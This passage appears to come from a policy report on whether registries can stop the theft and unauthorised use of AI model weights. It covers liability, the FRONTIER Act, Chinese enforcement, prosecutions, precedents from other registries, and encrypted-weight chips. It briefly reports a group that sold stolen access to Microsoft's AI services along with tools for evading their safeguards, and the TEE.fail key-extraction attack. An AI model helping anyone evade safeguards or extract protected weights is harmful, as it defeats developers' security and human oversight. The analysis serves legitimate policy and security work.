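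Someone harmed by a stolen copy might sue the developer it was stolen from. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts applied this to stolen copies, injured people could sue a defendant with money, and developers would have another reason to guard their weights. But a court might well decide that a thief's deliberate attack doesn't count as an unintended action by the model.

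A registry entry can also help establish when the original model existed. Weight tests often show that two models are related without showing which came first. For an open-weight model, the publication date usually settles this. For a closed model, the main evidence is the developer's own records, and a defendant can accuse the company of altering them. A hash filed with a government office months earlier would be much harder to dispute. The 2024 design doesn't collect hashes, so it would have to change to provide this evidence. It also lets developers wait until just before public release to register, so a thief who took an unfinished version could publish it before the original had an entry.

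The registry entry's description of security measures could also help. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and an entry filed before the theft would be decent evidence of what those measures were. But the entry could hurt the case of a developer that had described protections it never installed.

### Forbidding businesses to use unregistered models

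Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Only developers of large models would have to register, but the ban on use would cover companies, government bodies and individuals. Customers could ask for proof of registration before buying. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would at least be de-registered. De-registration would make its customers' use of the model illegal too, which could hurt a company that sells mainly to other businesses more than a fine would.

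McKernon and colleagues make the ban their main method of enforcement and treat fines on developers as a supplement. They argue that a government inspectorate can examine only as many companies as it has staff for, as the US tax authority has found, whereas the ban would give every large customer its own reason to check its suppliers. They compare this with the requirements that banks verify who their customers are and that American pharmacies check that a prescription for a controlled drug came from a licensed practitioner.

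Part of the registry would be public to make checking easy. Each model would have a unique identifier, and its developer would receive a digital certificate and a logo to show customers. Businesses would handle much of the remaining checking through contracts. For example, a phone maker would ask its supplier to guarantee that a model was registered, or that it was too small to need registration. Fines for users would start at a small fixed sum or percentage and rise to a substantial share of annual turnover for large organisations or serious violations. The rule could take effect 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, so that businesses had time to learn about it.

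The paper concedes that all this would work best between businesses. It says that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model is "unlikely to be a good use of public sector resources". That is surely right, but it means the registry's strongest penalty would rarely apply to people who run models at home.

Events in China suggest that pressure on businesses can work quickly. In August 2023, about two weeks before the country's generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store. The regulator didn't need to find each app's users, because one company controlled the store. The removals didn't affect copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

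Read literally, the proposals do not ban a thief from using a stolen model if its developer has registered it, because they forbid only the use of unregistered models.

This also weakens the argument that the offence would be easy to prove. In a theft case, prosecutors normally have to show that the defendant knew the model was stolen. Under the ban, they would only have to show that the defendant used a model that was large enough to qualify and missing from the registry. But the easiest way to show that an unknown model is large enough is to match it to a registered original, and the defendant could then argue that the model was registered all along.

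Legislators could require developers of closed models to list the companies allowed to run each one. The list would be fairly short, mainly the developer's subsidiaries and a few cloud providers. Anyone else who ran the model would commit an offence, and prosecutors could prove most of the case with the list and a match between the copy's weights and the registered model's. The rule would be unworkable for an open-weight model that people download millions of times a month.

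A certificate wouldn't solve the problem on its own. McKernon and colleagues compare theirs to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. Browser certificates work because a website has to prove, each time someone connects, that it holds a secret key matching its certificate. A logo or an identifier on a chatbot's page provides no such proof, and a seller of stolen access could display the genuine model's identifier. McKernon and colleagues do say that certificates would have to be hard to counterfeit.

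Fines have a limit of their own. If a business gains B from using an unregistered model, and the authorities would catch it with probability d, a fine F deters a purely calculating owner only if

d × F > B.

Suppose the gain is $200,000. Any fine above $400,000 would be enough to deter a public service with a 50% chance of being caught. If a firm uses the model privately and has a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 million, which most small firms couldn't pay. A fine based on turnover is weaker still against a criminal group that reports no turnover.

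### Does evasion identify the evader?

Hadfield and colleagues argue that avoiding registration is itself suspicious because registering is so easy. They are responding to the objection that only honest people will sign up for a registry.

A registry can shorten a search if officials already have a list of suspects. Suppose that 25 companies own enough chips to train a model above the threshold and 22 of them have registered. Officials could question the other three within a week. Those three may not have trained anything that large, but the registry has cut the number of companies to question from 25 to three.

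Absence from the registry does little to identify an unknown evader. Suppose a million people have computers that can run a copied model, and 100 of them are running a stolen one. A person chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of being one of the 100. Ruling out the 22 registered companies barely changes that figure. Nearly all the remaining people are unregistered because they were never required to register.

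A missing registry entry can strengthen the case against a suspect whom other evidence has already identified, but it can't identify one by itself. If a former employee says that a small company is running a frontier model, and the company has neither a registry entry nor a contract with the developer, investigators have a good reason to ask questions and might be able to persuade a judge to approve a search.

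### How the FRONTIER Act would treat a thief

The bills in Congress mostly regulate developers, and a thief may not count as one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer as an entity "that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Someone who only runs a stolen model doesn't meet that definition, so none of the bill's duties for developers would apply, even if that person sold access to thousands of customers.

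It is less clear whether a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model becomes a frontier developer. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together, so if a stolen model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the thief adds 2 × 10¹⁹, the result is still a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a broad reading, the thief has trained a frontier model. The text also supports a narrower reading, in which the thief has used only a ten-millionth of the original computation to adjust a frontier model that someone else trained. An awkward consequence of the broad reading is that every small business that fine-tuned a large enough open-weight model could become a frontier developer too.

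| What the person or company does | Frontier developer? | Must it register? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a stolen frontier model privately | No | No | None |
| Sells access to an unmodified stolen model | No | No | None |
| Fine-tunes a stolen model and keeps it private | Unclear | No, unless it passes the revenue and spending tests | Incident reports, on the broad reading |
| Fine-tunes a stolen model and sells access | Unclear | No, unless it passes the revenue and spending tests | Incident reports and a public report on the model, on the broad reading |
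| A large registered developer privately runs a rival's stolen model | Yes, because of its own models | It already has | No extra registration |

The entry in the last row results from registering companies instead of models. A large developer must have a current statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but it doesn't have to identify the models it operates in that statement. If the developer stole a rival's model, it would break other laws, but the theft would not make its statement false.

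Another draft statute, by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, explicitly defines a person who fine-tunes an existing model's weights as the developer of the fine-tuned model. This removes the ambiguity about fine-tuning, but someone who runs the stolen file unchanged would still fall outside the definition.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate U.S. House bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, also covers some people who fine-tune models. It treats them as developers if the Commerce Secretary decides that their changes caused a model to meet one of the bill's thresholds. This seems to exclude a thief whose stolen model already met a threshold, unless the changes caused it to meet another one, for example by giving it a dangerous new ability.

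Even a law that clearly required thieves to register might be hard to enforce against individuals in the United States. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish people for failing to register an illegal firearm if registering would have amounted to confessing a crime. A person who had stolen a model could make a similar argument. Companies don't have this protection. A law could also avoid the problem by punishing unauthorised use of a model instead of failure to register it.

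The July text's penalties are also designed for companies. A large developer without a current statement would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The smallest developer the rule covers has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so a full year of penalties would equal only about 1% of its average annual AI spending. Breaking the transparency and reporting rules could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

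The strongest power in the July bill is an emergency order. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a present or approaching danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. But because the order applies to frontier developers, the Secretary could suspend the victim's use of a stolen model without stopping a thief who was running an unchanged copy.

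According to the summary, federal officials also could not restrict a frontier model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Police could presumably still seize a stolen copy as evidence of theft. It would be sensible for the bill to confirm that they can, and to let emergency orders cover anyone who controls a copy.

### What the victim would have to report

The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a qualifying incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and say whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to include a hash, a fingerprint or a suspect's name, though the department could ask for more by regulation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also inform the police within 24 hours.

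The other U.S. House bill gives developers seven days to report, or less if harm is imminent, but requires information that would be more useful to investigators. Developers would have to describe any known or suspected attacker, the method of attack and the weakness that let the attacker in. They would also have to report failed attempts that had a credible chance of success. The department could pass all this to the police and intelligence agencies. With some exceptions, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, though it could still be used against the thief. This protection should make companies less likely to delay reporting while they consult lawyers. A developer that broke the rules could have to pay up to $2 million a day.

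California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey of the three laws. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an ordinary incident. It counts the theft of weights as an incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report a theft that has caused neither. The thief may have had the weights for months before the developer has to report the theft.

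These duties do little if the thief steals from someone other than the developer. The FRONTIER Act requires a frontier developer to report incidents involving its own frontier models. Fireworks AI, which lost customers' unfinished weights in October, mainly runs models that others developed. A company like it would have no duty to report a theft unless it had also trained a frontier model. The developer would have to report the theft, but only after the host had told it. The bill lets any member of the public file a report voluntarily, and a responsible host might, but it would be better to require hosts to report.

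Speed matters most in the first hours. If the theft is still under way, officials can ask network companies to block the transfer, and if the file has reached a rented server, they can ask the cloud company to preserve it. Once the thief has made several copies on disconnected drives, officials can do much less. They can still use a report of the theft to warn hosting sites to look for the model and to help investigators connect later discoveries to the theft. Acting on a report requires an office with enough staff, and the July text gives the new office no budget beyond developers' registration fees.

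### Enforcement in China

China has the most experience of enforcing AI registration. Its 2023 rules exempt private use, even of a stolen model, so a thief would have to register the model only when offering it to the public. An operator that ignores the rules faces a warning and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. The earlier rules on algorithms allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), which would hardly affect a profitable company, so suspension is the more serious penalty.

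In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a three-month campaign against AI misuse. Services that had skipped the required filing were among the first targets. On June 20, the agency reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and acted against over 3,700 accounts. The product total covers both unfiled services and products with other violations, such as apps that digitally undress people in photographs.

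Even so, 3,500 is more than twice the 1,586 filed services and registered applications that China counted a year later. Many operators evidently ignored the rules, and the authorities could find them in large numbers when they looked. The products had names, users and usually an app store or website that officials could contact. The figures don't cover private copies, which the campaign wasn't designed to find and which are mostly legal.

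Chinese law requires faster reporting of breaches than the American bills would. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. The rule could cover the theft of valuable weights, although it deals with damage to networks and data in general, not AI models specifically.

### Prosecutions for theft

A government doesn't need a registry to prosecute someone who steals a model. American law already punishes stealing a trade secret, or knowingly keeping a stolen one, with up to 10 years in prison. If the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, the maximum is 15 years.

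The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that such cases can succeed. A jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft. Google's records of his uploads were central to the investigation. Google had these records because it monitored its network, and a registry entry could have added little to them.

The verdict also came more than three and a half years after Ding began copying documents, and a stolen model would probably have been obsolete by then. The prospect of prison may deter other employees, but the punishment comes too late to prevent most of the harm the copy could do.

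Another case never reached a verdict because the defendant left the country. In June 2018, federal agents searched the home of Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer whom they suspected of taking source code for self-driving cars. Wang flew to Guangzhou that night. Prosecutors announced charges in May 2023, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China. The prosecutors knew the suspect's name, employer and destination, which is far more information than a registry could have provided.

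### Banning possession of some models

Legislators can also ban a kind of model, so that the police don't have to prove that a copy was stolen or unregistered. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply AI models made to produce images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. The definition covers electronic data as well as programs, so a file of weights can qualify.

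Before this, British prosecutors relied on laws about the images. In October 2024 a court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. Nelson had offered to make images for an undercover police officer. The new offence would let the police act when they find the tool, without first linking it to a particular image.

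This avoids many of a registry's difficulties, because it doesn't matter how much computation the model took, who developed it or whether the defendant stole it. A small fine-tuned image model, far below any registration threshold, is as illegal as a large one. But the police still have to find the files, and they will probably find most of them as they found Nelson's, through undercover work or a search for something else.

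The approach works only for models whose purpose nobody can defend. A stolen general-purpose model can write malicious software, but it can also summarise a contract, and an identical open-weight model may be legal to own. A ban on possessing any model that could help a criminal would cover most models in ordinary use. Legislators could instead ban possession of stolen weights, but American trade-secret law already does much the same where prosecutors can prove that the person holding the weights knew they were stolen.

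### Anonymous and foreign defendants

A company can sue people whose names it doesn't know. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unnamed people. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and selling others access, along with tools for evading the safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Two months later, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

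The lawsuit disrupted the group because its business ran through a website within reach of an American court. The group also depended on Microsoft's servers, which had let Microsoft revoke its access in the summer of 2024, months before suing. If the group had been selling access to a stolen copy running on its own computers in Iran, the court could perhaps have seized the website's address, but the model would have kept running.

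Some legislators want registration to help with foreign defendants. A bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn would require foreign AI developers to register an agent and would create a public registry of those developers. An injured customer could send legal papers to an agent in the United States, which could help when a legitimate foreign company sells to Americans. If the company refused to register, a court could go after its American revenue. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would have no reason to appoint an agent and would probably have no American revenue for a court to go after.

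### Copies that survive a judgment

Even when a plaintiff wins completely, the ruling applies only to particular people and the files they control. A judge can order a defendant to delete a model and jail them for disobeying, but it is hard to verify that no backup exists.

If each of N copies has an independent chance q of being found and deleted, the chance of removing them all is

qᴺ.

If each copy independently has a 90% chance of being found, the chance of finding all of them is about 35% for ten copies and 0.003% for a hundred. The chance is even lower if people make new copies during the search. Deleting most copies may still be worthwhile because it makes the model harder for casual users to obtain, but it can't restore the developer's exclusive control.

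Wide distribution can also weaken the legal case. A film-industry group sued Andrew Bunner, a programmer, for republishing DVD-decryption code that contained one of its trade secrets. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against Bunner because the code had probably spread so widely by the time the group sought the order that it was no longer secret. The person who first leaks a model remains liable, but someone who downloads it from a public site a month later may have a good defence under trade-secret law.

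A developer could also claim copyright, but it's unclear whether weights qualify, because American copyright protects works by human authors and a computer calculates a model's weights during training. Meta used copyright notices to get links to the leaked LLaMA weights removed, but until courts settle the question, a developer can't be sure of winning against a site or person that refuses to comply with such a notice. A registry entry could show whose model it was and when it existed, but it wouldn't make the weights a trade secret again or give them copyright protection.

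## What have registries of other things achieved against people who evade them?

Advocates of AI registries treat existing government registries of dangerous things as precedents. McKernon and colleagues draw on American registries of drugs, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and on the European Union's REACH rules, under which companies must register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. They compare what each registry collects, not how well it works. A company that wants to keep selling chemicals in Europe will register, so its compliance is poor evidence of how well registries work against people who want to stay hidden. Registries of guns, stolen phones, pathogens and images of child sexual abuse are better tests, because they have to deal with people who don't want to comply.

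### Guns without serial numbers

The United States has no national gun registry, and a 1986 law forbids the federal government to build one. Instead, licensed manufacturers stamp a serial number on each gun, and dealers record who bought it. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace the number from the manufacturer to the dealer and then to the first buyer.

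Gun tracing works well. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, calculated that ATF identified a source for more than 80% of the guns it traced in 2025, the highest share in data going back to 2012. But the first buyer is usually not the person police are looking for. According to ProPublica, police found 87% of the 2.3 million guns that ATF traced between 2017 and 2023 with someone other than the first buyer. Matching a stolen AI model to a registry entry has a similar weakness, because the entry leads to the developer the model was stolen from.

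In the late 2010s, gun kits became a popular way to avoid serial numbers. Sellers left the frame, the part that legally counts as the gun, slightly unfinished. According to Giffords (2026), a group that campaigns against gun violence, this let them claim they weren't selling a gun, so they didn't stamp serial numbers or run background checks on buyers. Many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts 1,629 home-made guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing in 2017, and 27,490 in 2023, though part of the increase probably came from police learning to recognise and report them.

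California first regulated the owners of home-made guns, who from 2019 had to obtain a serial number for each one. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates that by 2021 such guns still made up about 20% of the crime guns police recovered. Regulating the sellers seems to have worked better. In August 2022 a federal rule began treating nearly complete kits as guns, so sellers had to mark them with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. Several states passed similar laws. The Trace (2024) reports that police in California recovered over 23% fewer home-made guns in 2023 than in 2021, a much steeper fall than for other crime guns.

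The market was unusually easy to disrupt because one company, Polymer80, had made more than 88% of the identifiable home-made guns found at American crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. Polymer80 effectively shut down after lawsuits and the new rule.

This is encouraging, but other evidence is less clear. ATF traced an average of about 10,560 home-made guns a year from California in 2022 and 2023, close to the state's own count for its peak year. The two counts may differ because police submitted a larger share of guns for tracing. Nationally, ATF's total rose by 1% between 2022 and 2023, but it includes devices that convert a gun to automatic fire. Without those devices, which ATF also counts separately, the total fell by about 11%.

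Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, surveyed gun owners in December 2024. Among those who had acquired their latest home-made gun within two years, 67% had undergone a background check for it, compared with 45% of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The recent group contained only 40 people, too few to show that the rule on new sales caused the difference. They also estimated that Americans already own about 4.9 million home-made guns without serial numbers, which the rule doesn't affect.

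Some people are now switching from kits to 3D printers, which let them make guns without buying from a kit seller. Kriegstein (2026) reported in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* that New York police had seized 199 home-made guns by August 10, 2026, up from 168 in the same period of 2025 but well below the 304 of 2024. A police spokesperson said that 3D-printed guns were still increasing. The same month, a federal judge ruled the kit rule unconstitutional, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions*. The Supreme Court had upheld the rule the year before, but on a different legal question.

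It is also unclear whether recording guns reduces violence. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found inconclusive evidence about sales records and registration. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND (2026) is more confident that requiring a permit before purchase may reduce homicides, though RAND still rates that evidence as limited. A permit is a kind of licence, so this is a better argument for licensing AI models than for registering them.

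### Stolen phones

Every mobile phone sends the network an identifying number, called an IMEI. When an owner reports a theft, the network can add the number to a block list and refuse to connect the phone. Many networks share their lists through the GSMA, the industry's trade body. An AI registry has no comparable way to stop a model from running.

Even so, blocking hasn't made phone theft rare. According to GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025), the networks that share their lists still report thefts equal to about 1% of active subscribers each year. This is a rough measure, because people report lost phones as stolen and some make false insurance claims. Without blocking, theft might have risen as phones became more valuable.

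Some thieves evaded the lists by reprogramming a phone's IMEI, occasionally by setting every digit to zero. Manufacturers made reprogramming harder, but in the early 2000s most networks chose not to install the equipment needed to block listed phones, so thieves could still sell them to those networks' customers.

Partial coverage is a serious weakness because a thief needs only one network that will accept the phone. If a phone would sell for P in a country that doesn't block it, and shipping costs s, the thief still gets

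P − s.

Shipping stolen phones abroad is cheap enough to support a large export trade. In October 2025, London police said they had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Sending a file of model weights costs almost nothing.

Colombia has gone further than most countries by keeping, since 2011, a list of every phone allowed to connect as well as a list of stolen ones. The list of allowed phones is much like a rule that only registered AI models may run. After six years, the country's chief prosecutor said the blocking wasn't working, according to Fundación Karisma's *A tracker in your pocket*. Karisma, a digital-rights group, opposes the registry because it ties each phone to a named person, and gives no theft figures for the later years.

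Locking the phone itself may have done more. In 2013 Apple introduced a lock that stops a thief from reactivating an iPhone on any network without the owner's password. Over the next year, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London halved. These figures come from officials who had campaigned for such locks, and other things may have changed in those cities. The improvement in London didn't last, and thieves took more than 90,000 phones there in 2022 and about 117,000 in 2024. They can sell a locked phone for parts, or snatch a phone while its owner is using it and get into the banking apps.

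### Dangerous pathogens

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The United States already had a pathogen registry, which Congress had ordered in 1996 after Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by mail from a laboratory supplier. The registry covered only laboratories that sent or received certain pathogens. A laboratory that only stored anthrax didn't have to register, so the FBI had no complete list of who held it.

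The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which fairly few laboratories used. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples from about 20 of them and found that eight had the same four genetic markers as the spores in the letters. It linked all eight to a flask at an Army laboratory in Maryland and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors filed charges. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

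If the FBI was right about Ivins, a complete list of laboratories would have shortened the investigation but not prevented the attack, because Ivins had lawful access to the flask. The sample comparison also depended on luck. A sample that Ivins submitted in April 2002 lacked the markers. An earlier sample contained them, but the FBI had rejected it because Ivins had used the wrong kind of tube, and only a duplicate kept by an outside scientist survived. An AI registry that held hashes would depend less on luck.

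In 2002 Congress extended registration to every laboratory that possesses the listed pathogens. According to McKernon and colleagues, a laboratory must now declare which listed pathogens it holds, who has access and how it protects them. Inspectors check the answers, and the government runs background checks on key staff. Between 2004 and 2010, registered laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases. Investigators confirmed one loss, during shipping, and no thefts. That is a good record, but attacks with such pathogens were already so rare that nobody can tell how many the registry prevented.

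The figures also exclude anything that nobody reported. In 2014, workers clearing a government storeroom in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that no inventory had listed. Three years later, Canadian scientists announced that they had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from about $100,000 worth of DNA ordered by mail. A list of laboratories that hold a virus offers less protection once someone can build the virus from its published genetic sequence.

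### Known images of child abuse

Hash lists of child abuse images are the closest precedent for a model registry, because an image is also a file that anyone can copy. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, reduces each image to 144 numbers that describe how its brightness changes from place to place. Resizing the image barely alters them. If a and b are the numbers for two images, a program can declare a match when

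Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

falls below a chosen limit. Companies compare the images that users upload with lists of known ones. American law requires them to report any abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but not to look for them.

The method finds known images on a very large scale. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, most of them from Meta's services. A list of known files works well here because so much of the material is repeated. In late 2020, Facebook found that more than 90% of the material it reported was identical or very similar to something it had reported before, and that copies of six videos accounted for more than half of it.

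A registry of abuse images detects much less when companies don't check files against it. In 2022, Apple abandoned a plan to scan users' photographs, and in 2023 it filed only 267 reports with NCMEC. Later in 2023, Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default, so it can't see the images people send. NCMEC's count fell to 20.5 million reports in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new way of grouping reports, but the number of separate incidents also fell, to 29.2 million. There is no reason to think abuse fell by the same proportion.

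People can also evade the lists by altering an image or making a new one. Researchers at Imperial College London showed in 2022 that tiny changes could hide more than 99.9% of images from five widely available matching methods while leaving the pictures recognisable. The five did not include PhotoDNA. Generative AI makes the problem worse because a newly generated image isn't on any list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

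There is very strong evidence that hash lists find known child sexual abuse images, but only weak evidence that they reduce abuse, because the statistics count reports rather than offences. The lists also have a legal advantage over a model registry. Almost nobody may lawfully possess these images, so a match is nearly always worth reporting, whereas a match with an open-weight model would usually lead to a lawful user.

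### Which of these advantages do model weights share?

The registries worked best when evaders depended on a third party, such as a kit seller or a website. The next table compares the four cases with model weights.

| | Gun kits | Stolen phones | Pathogens | Abuse images | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is copying difficult? | Yes | Yes | Not for a trained microbiologist | No | No |
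| Are there few sources? | Yes, until 3D printing spread | No, anyone's phone will do | Yes | No | Only for closed models |
| Can a network refuse service? | No | Yes, if it takes part | No | Yes, when people share them online | Yes, when people share them or rent chips |
| Does a match usually reveal wrongdoing? | No | Yes | Only outside a registered laboratory | Yes | Only for closed models |

Closed models start with the most important advantage, a small number of sources. Only the developer and a few partners hold the weights, so an office could check how well each protects them. One leak can end that advantage permanently. When Polymer80 closed, each gun kit it didn't sell meant one fewer gun in circulation. Shutting down a site that hosts a leaked model does much less if even one visitor has kept a copy.

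Pathogens are more like model weights than guns are, since a person with one vial can grow more. But copying weights takes no skill and carries no physical risk, while growing anthrax and turning it into a fine powder takes skill and equipment, and a mistake can kill the person doing it.

Experience with abuse images suggests that checking uploads against a list of closed models would catch many openly shared copies, but not a file that a thief keeps private.

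### Encryption software or centrifuges?

One argument against any such control is that weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, but copies of PGP soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, partly because the export rules treated printed material differently. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in 2000.

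Like PGP, a model is a file that people can copy and run in private, and it has many lawful uses. A centrifuge, by contrast, is a precision machine, and a bomb programme needs thousands of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. Producing that from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. One of Iran's early centrifuges did about one unit a year, so a country would need about 5,000 of them running for a year. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a factory that size.

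Export controls on encryption did have an effect in the 1990s, mainly on companies. Netscape gave most foreign customers a version of its browser with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995, a French student took eight days to break one. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the 128-bit keys in the American version would have taken the same equipment 2⁸⁸ times as long. The law therefore kept ordinary foreign customers on weak encryption for years, while anyone who really wanted strong encryption could get PGP. A model registry would probably also affect companies and ordinary users more than people determined to evade it.

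The more serious objection is that PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas a large model needs a lot of expensive memory and processing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes an argument that computing power is a good target for regulation because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Gomes proposes an international body with a role like the nuclear agency's.

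The comparison with centrifuges fits training a frontier model well but running a copy poorly, because the expensive stage is over once the model is trained. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years of work and many imported parts to enrich uranium with them. Stolen weights are closer to the enriched uranium itself, and anyone can copy them.

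Two desktop computers were enough to run Kimi K2 Thinking, and equally capable models are quickly getting cheaper to run. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that answers as good as GPT-3.5's became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. The newest stolen model might still be too expensive for most individuals to run, but that will probably change soon.

Hardware limits how much someone can do at once with a copy of a model more than it limits who can have one. A person with a single server might run a few dozen conversations or agents at a time, while an operation running 10,000 agents against different companies would need far more chips and would be easier to notice. This constrains large cyberattacks and mass fraud, but it offers little protection against someone who needs a model's help with one dangerous project, such as making a pathogen, and can wait a few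 days for the answers.

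## Could a registry prevent unauthorised use if chips or online services enforced it?

A registry entry can't stop a file from running, but a government could add controls that depend on it. Chips could decrypt only registered models, cloud companies could rent computers only to approved customers, and websites could turn away AI agents that have no registered operator. Developers could also train their models so that a stolen copy lacks the most dangerous abilities.

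| Barrier | State in late 2026 | Main cost | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights that only approved chips can run | On sale for data centres, but weak against the machine's owner | Dependence on whoever holds the keys | Any file that already exists unencrypted |
| Control of computing power | In force for large Chinese customers abroad, with chip tracking before Congress | Checks on many lawful customers | Small deployments, and those on smuggled, older or consumer hardware |
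| Refusal of service to unidentified agents | Early commercial systems | Honest users turned away by mistake | Copies that work offline or pose as people |
| Training that leaves dangerous abilities out | Promising results in small research models | Loss of some useful knowledge | Older models, and users who supply the missing knowledge |

### Weights that run only on approved chips

The encryption that recent Nvidia chips offer for a cloud customer's data can also hide a model's weights from the person who owns the machine. A registry could use it as follows:

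1. The developer encrypts the weights W with a secret key k, and distributes only the encrypted file, c = E(k, W).
2. The chip's manufacturer builds a private signing key into each chip and publishes the matching public key.
3. When somebody tries to run the model, the chip signs a report of its identity, software and security settings.
4. The key holder, which could be the developer or a regulator, checks the report and confirms that the registry allows this operator to run this model.
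5. The key holder sends k in a form that only that chip can open.
6. The chip recovers the weights, W = D(k, c), inside protected memory and gives the operator only the model's answers.

If the keys expired every month, the developer could also withdraw a model by not renewing them. If Mistral had sealed the Miqu file this way before giving it to early customers, other people probably couldn't have run the copy that an employee leaked.

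Much of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to offer a protected mode of this kind, and in a 2024 benchmark the company Phala found that the mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The larger drawback is dependence on the key holder. A hospital that wants to run a model without any outside connection would still have to contact the key holder for keys, and the model would stop if the key holder went bankrupt or had an outage.

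The protected mode is also weakest against dishonest operators, the people a registry would most need to stop. Its main users are cloud companies, which have good reason to guard their machines, whereas a dishonest operator would have the machine to itself for years. In October 2025, American researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker could then use those keys to undermine the signed reports for Nvidia's chips too. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will withstand physical attacks.

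A single success would be enough to release the weights permanently. If 1,000 operators each had an independent 0.1% chance of extracting them in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be about 63%.

OML, the permission scheme of Cheng and colleagues, would lock the model itself and so work on any chip. To ask a question x, a user sends the owner a disguised version, h(x). The owner returns a permission pₓ that works only for that question, and the model answers properly when it receives both x and pₓ. The scheme has to build the permission check into the model's own calculations, because the user could delete a separate check.

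Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if a very strong form of program scrambling, known as indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for such models. Nobody can yet apply it to anything close to a large language model. They also show that each authorised answer helps a user who wants to train an unlocked imitation. Under simplified assumptions, the user can probably succeed after about

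N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error the user will tolerate, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. An owner could therefore keep N low by limiting how much each customer uses the model, but few customers would pay for a model they can hardly use. The researchers expect the full version to take years, and compare it with the decades that cryptographers spent on making it practical to compute with encrypted data.

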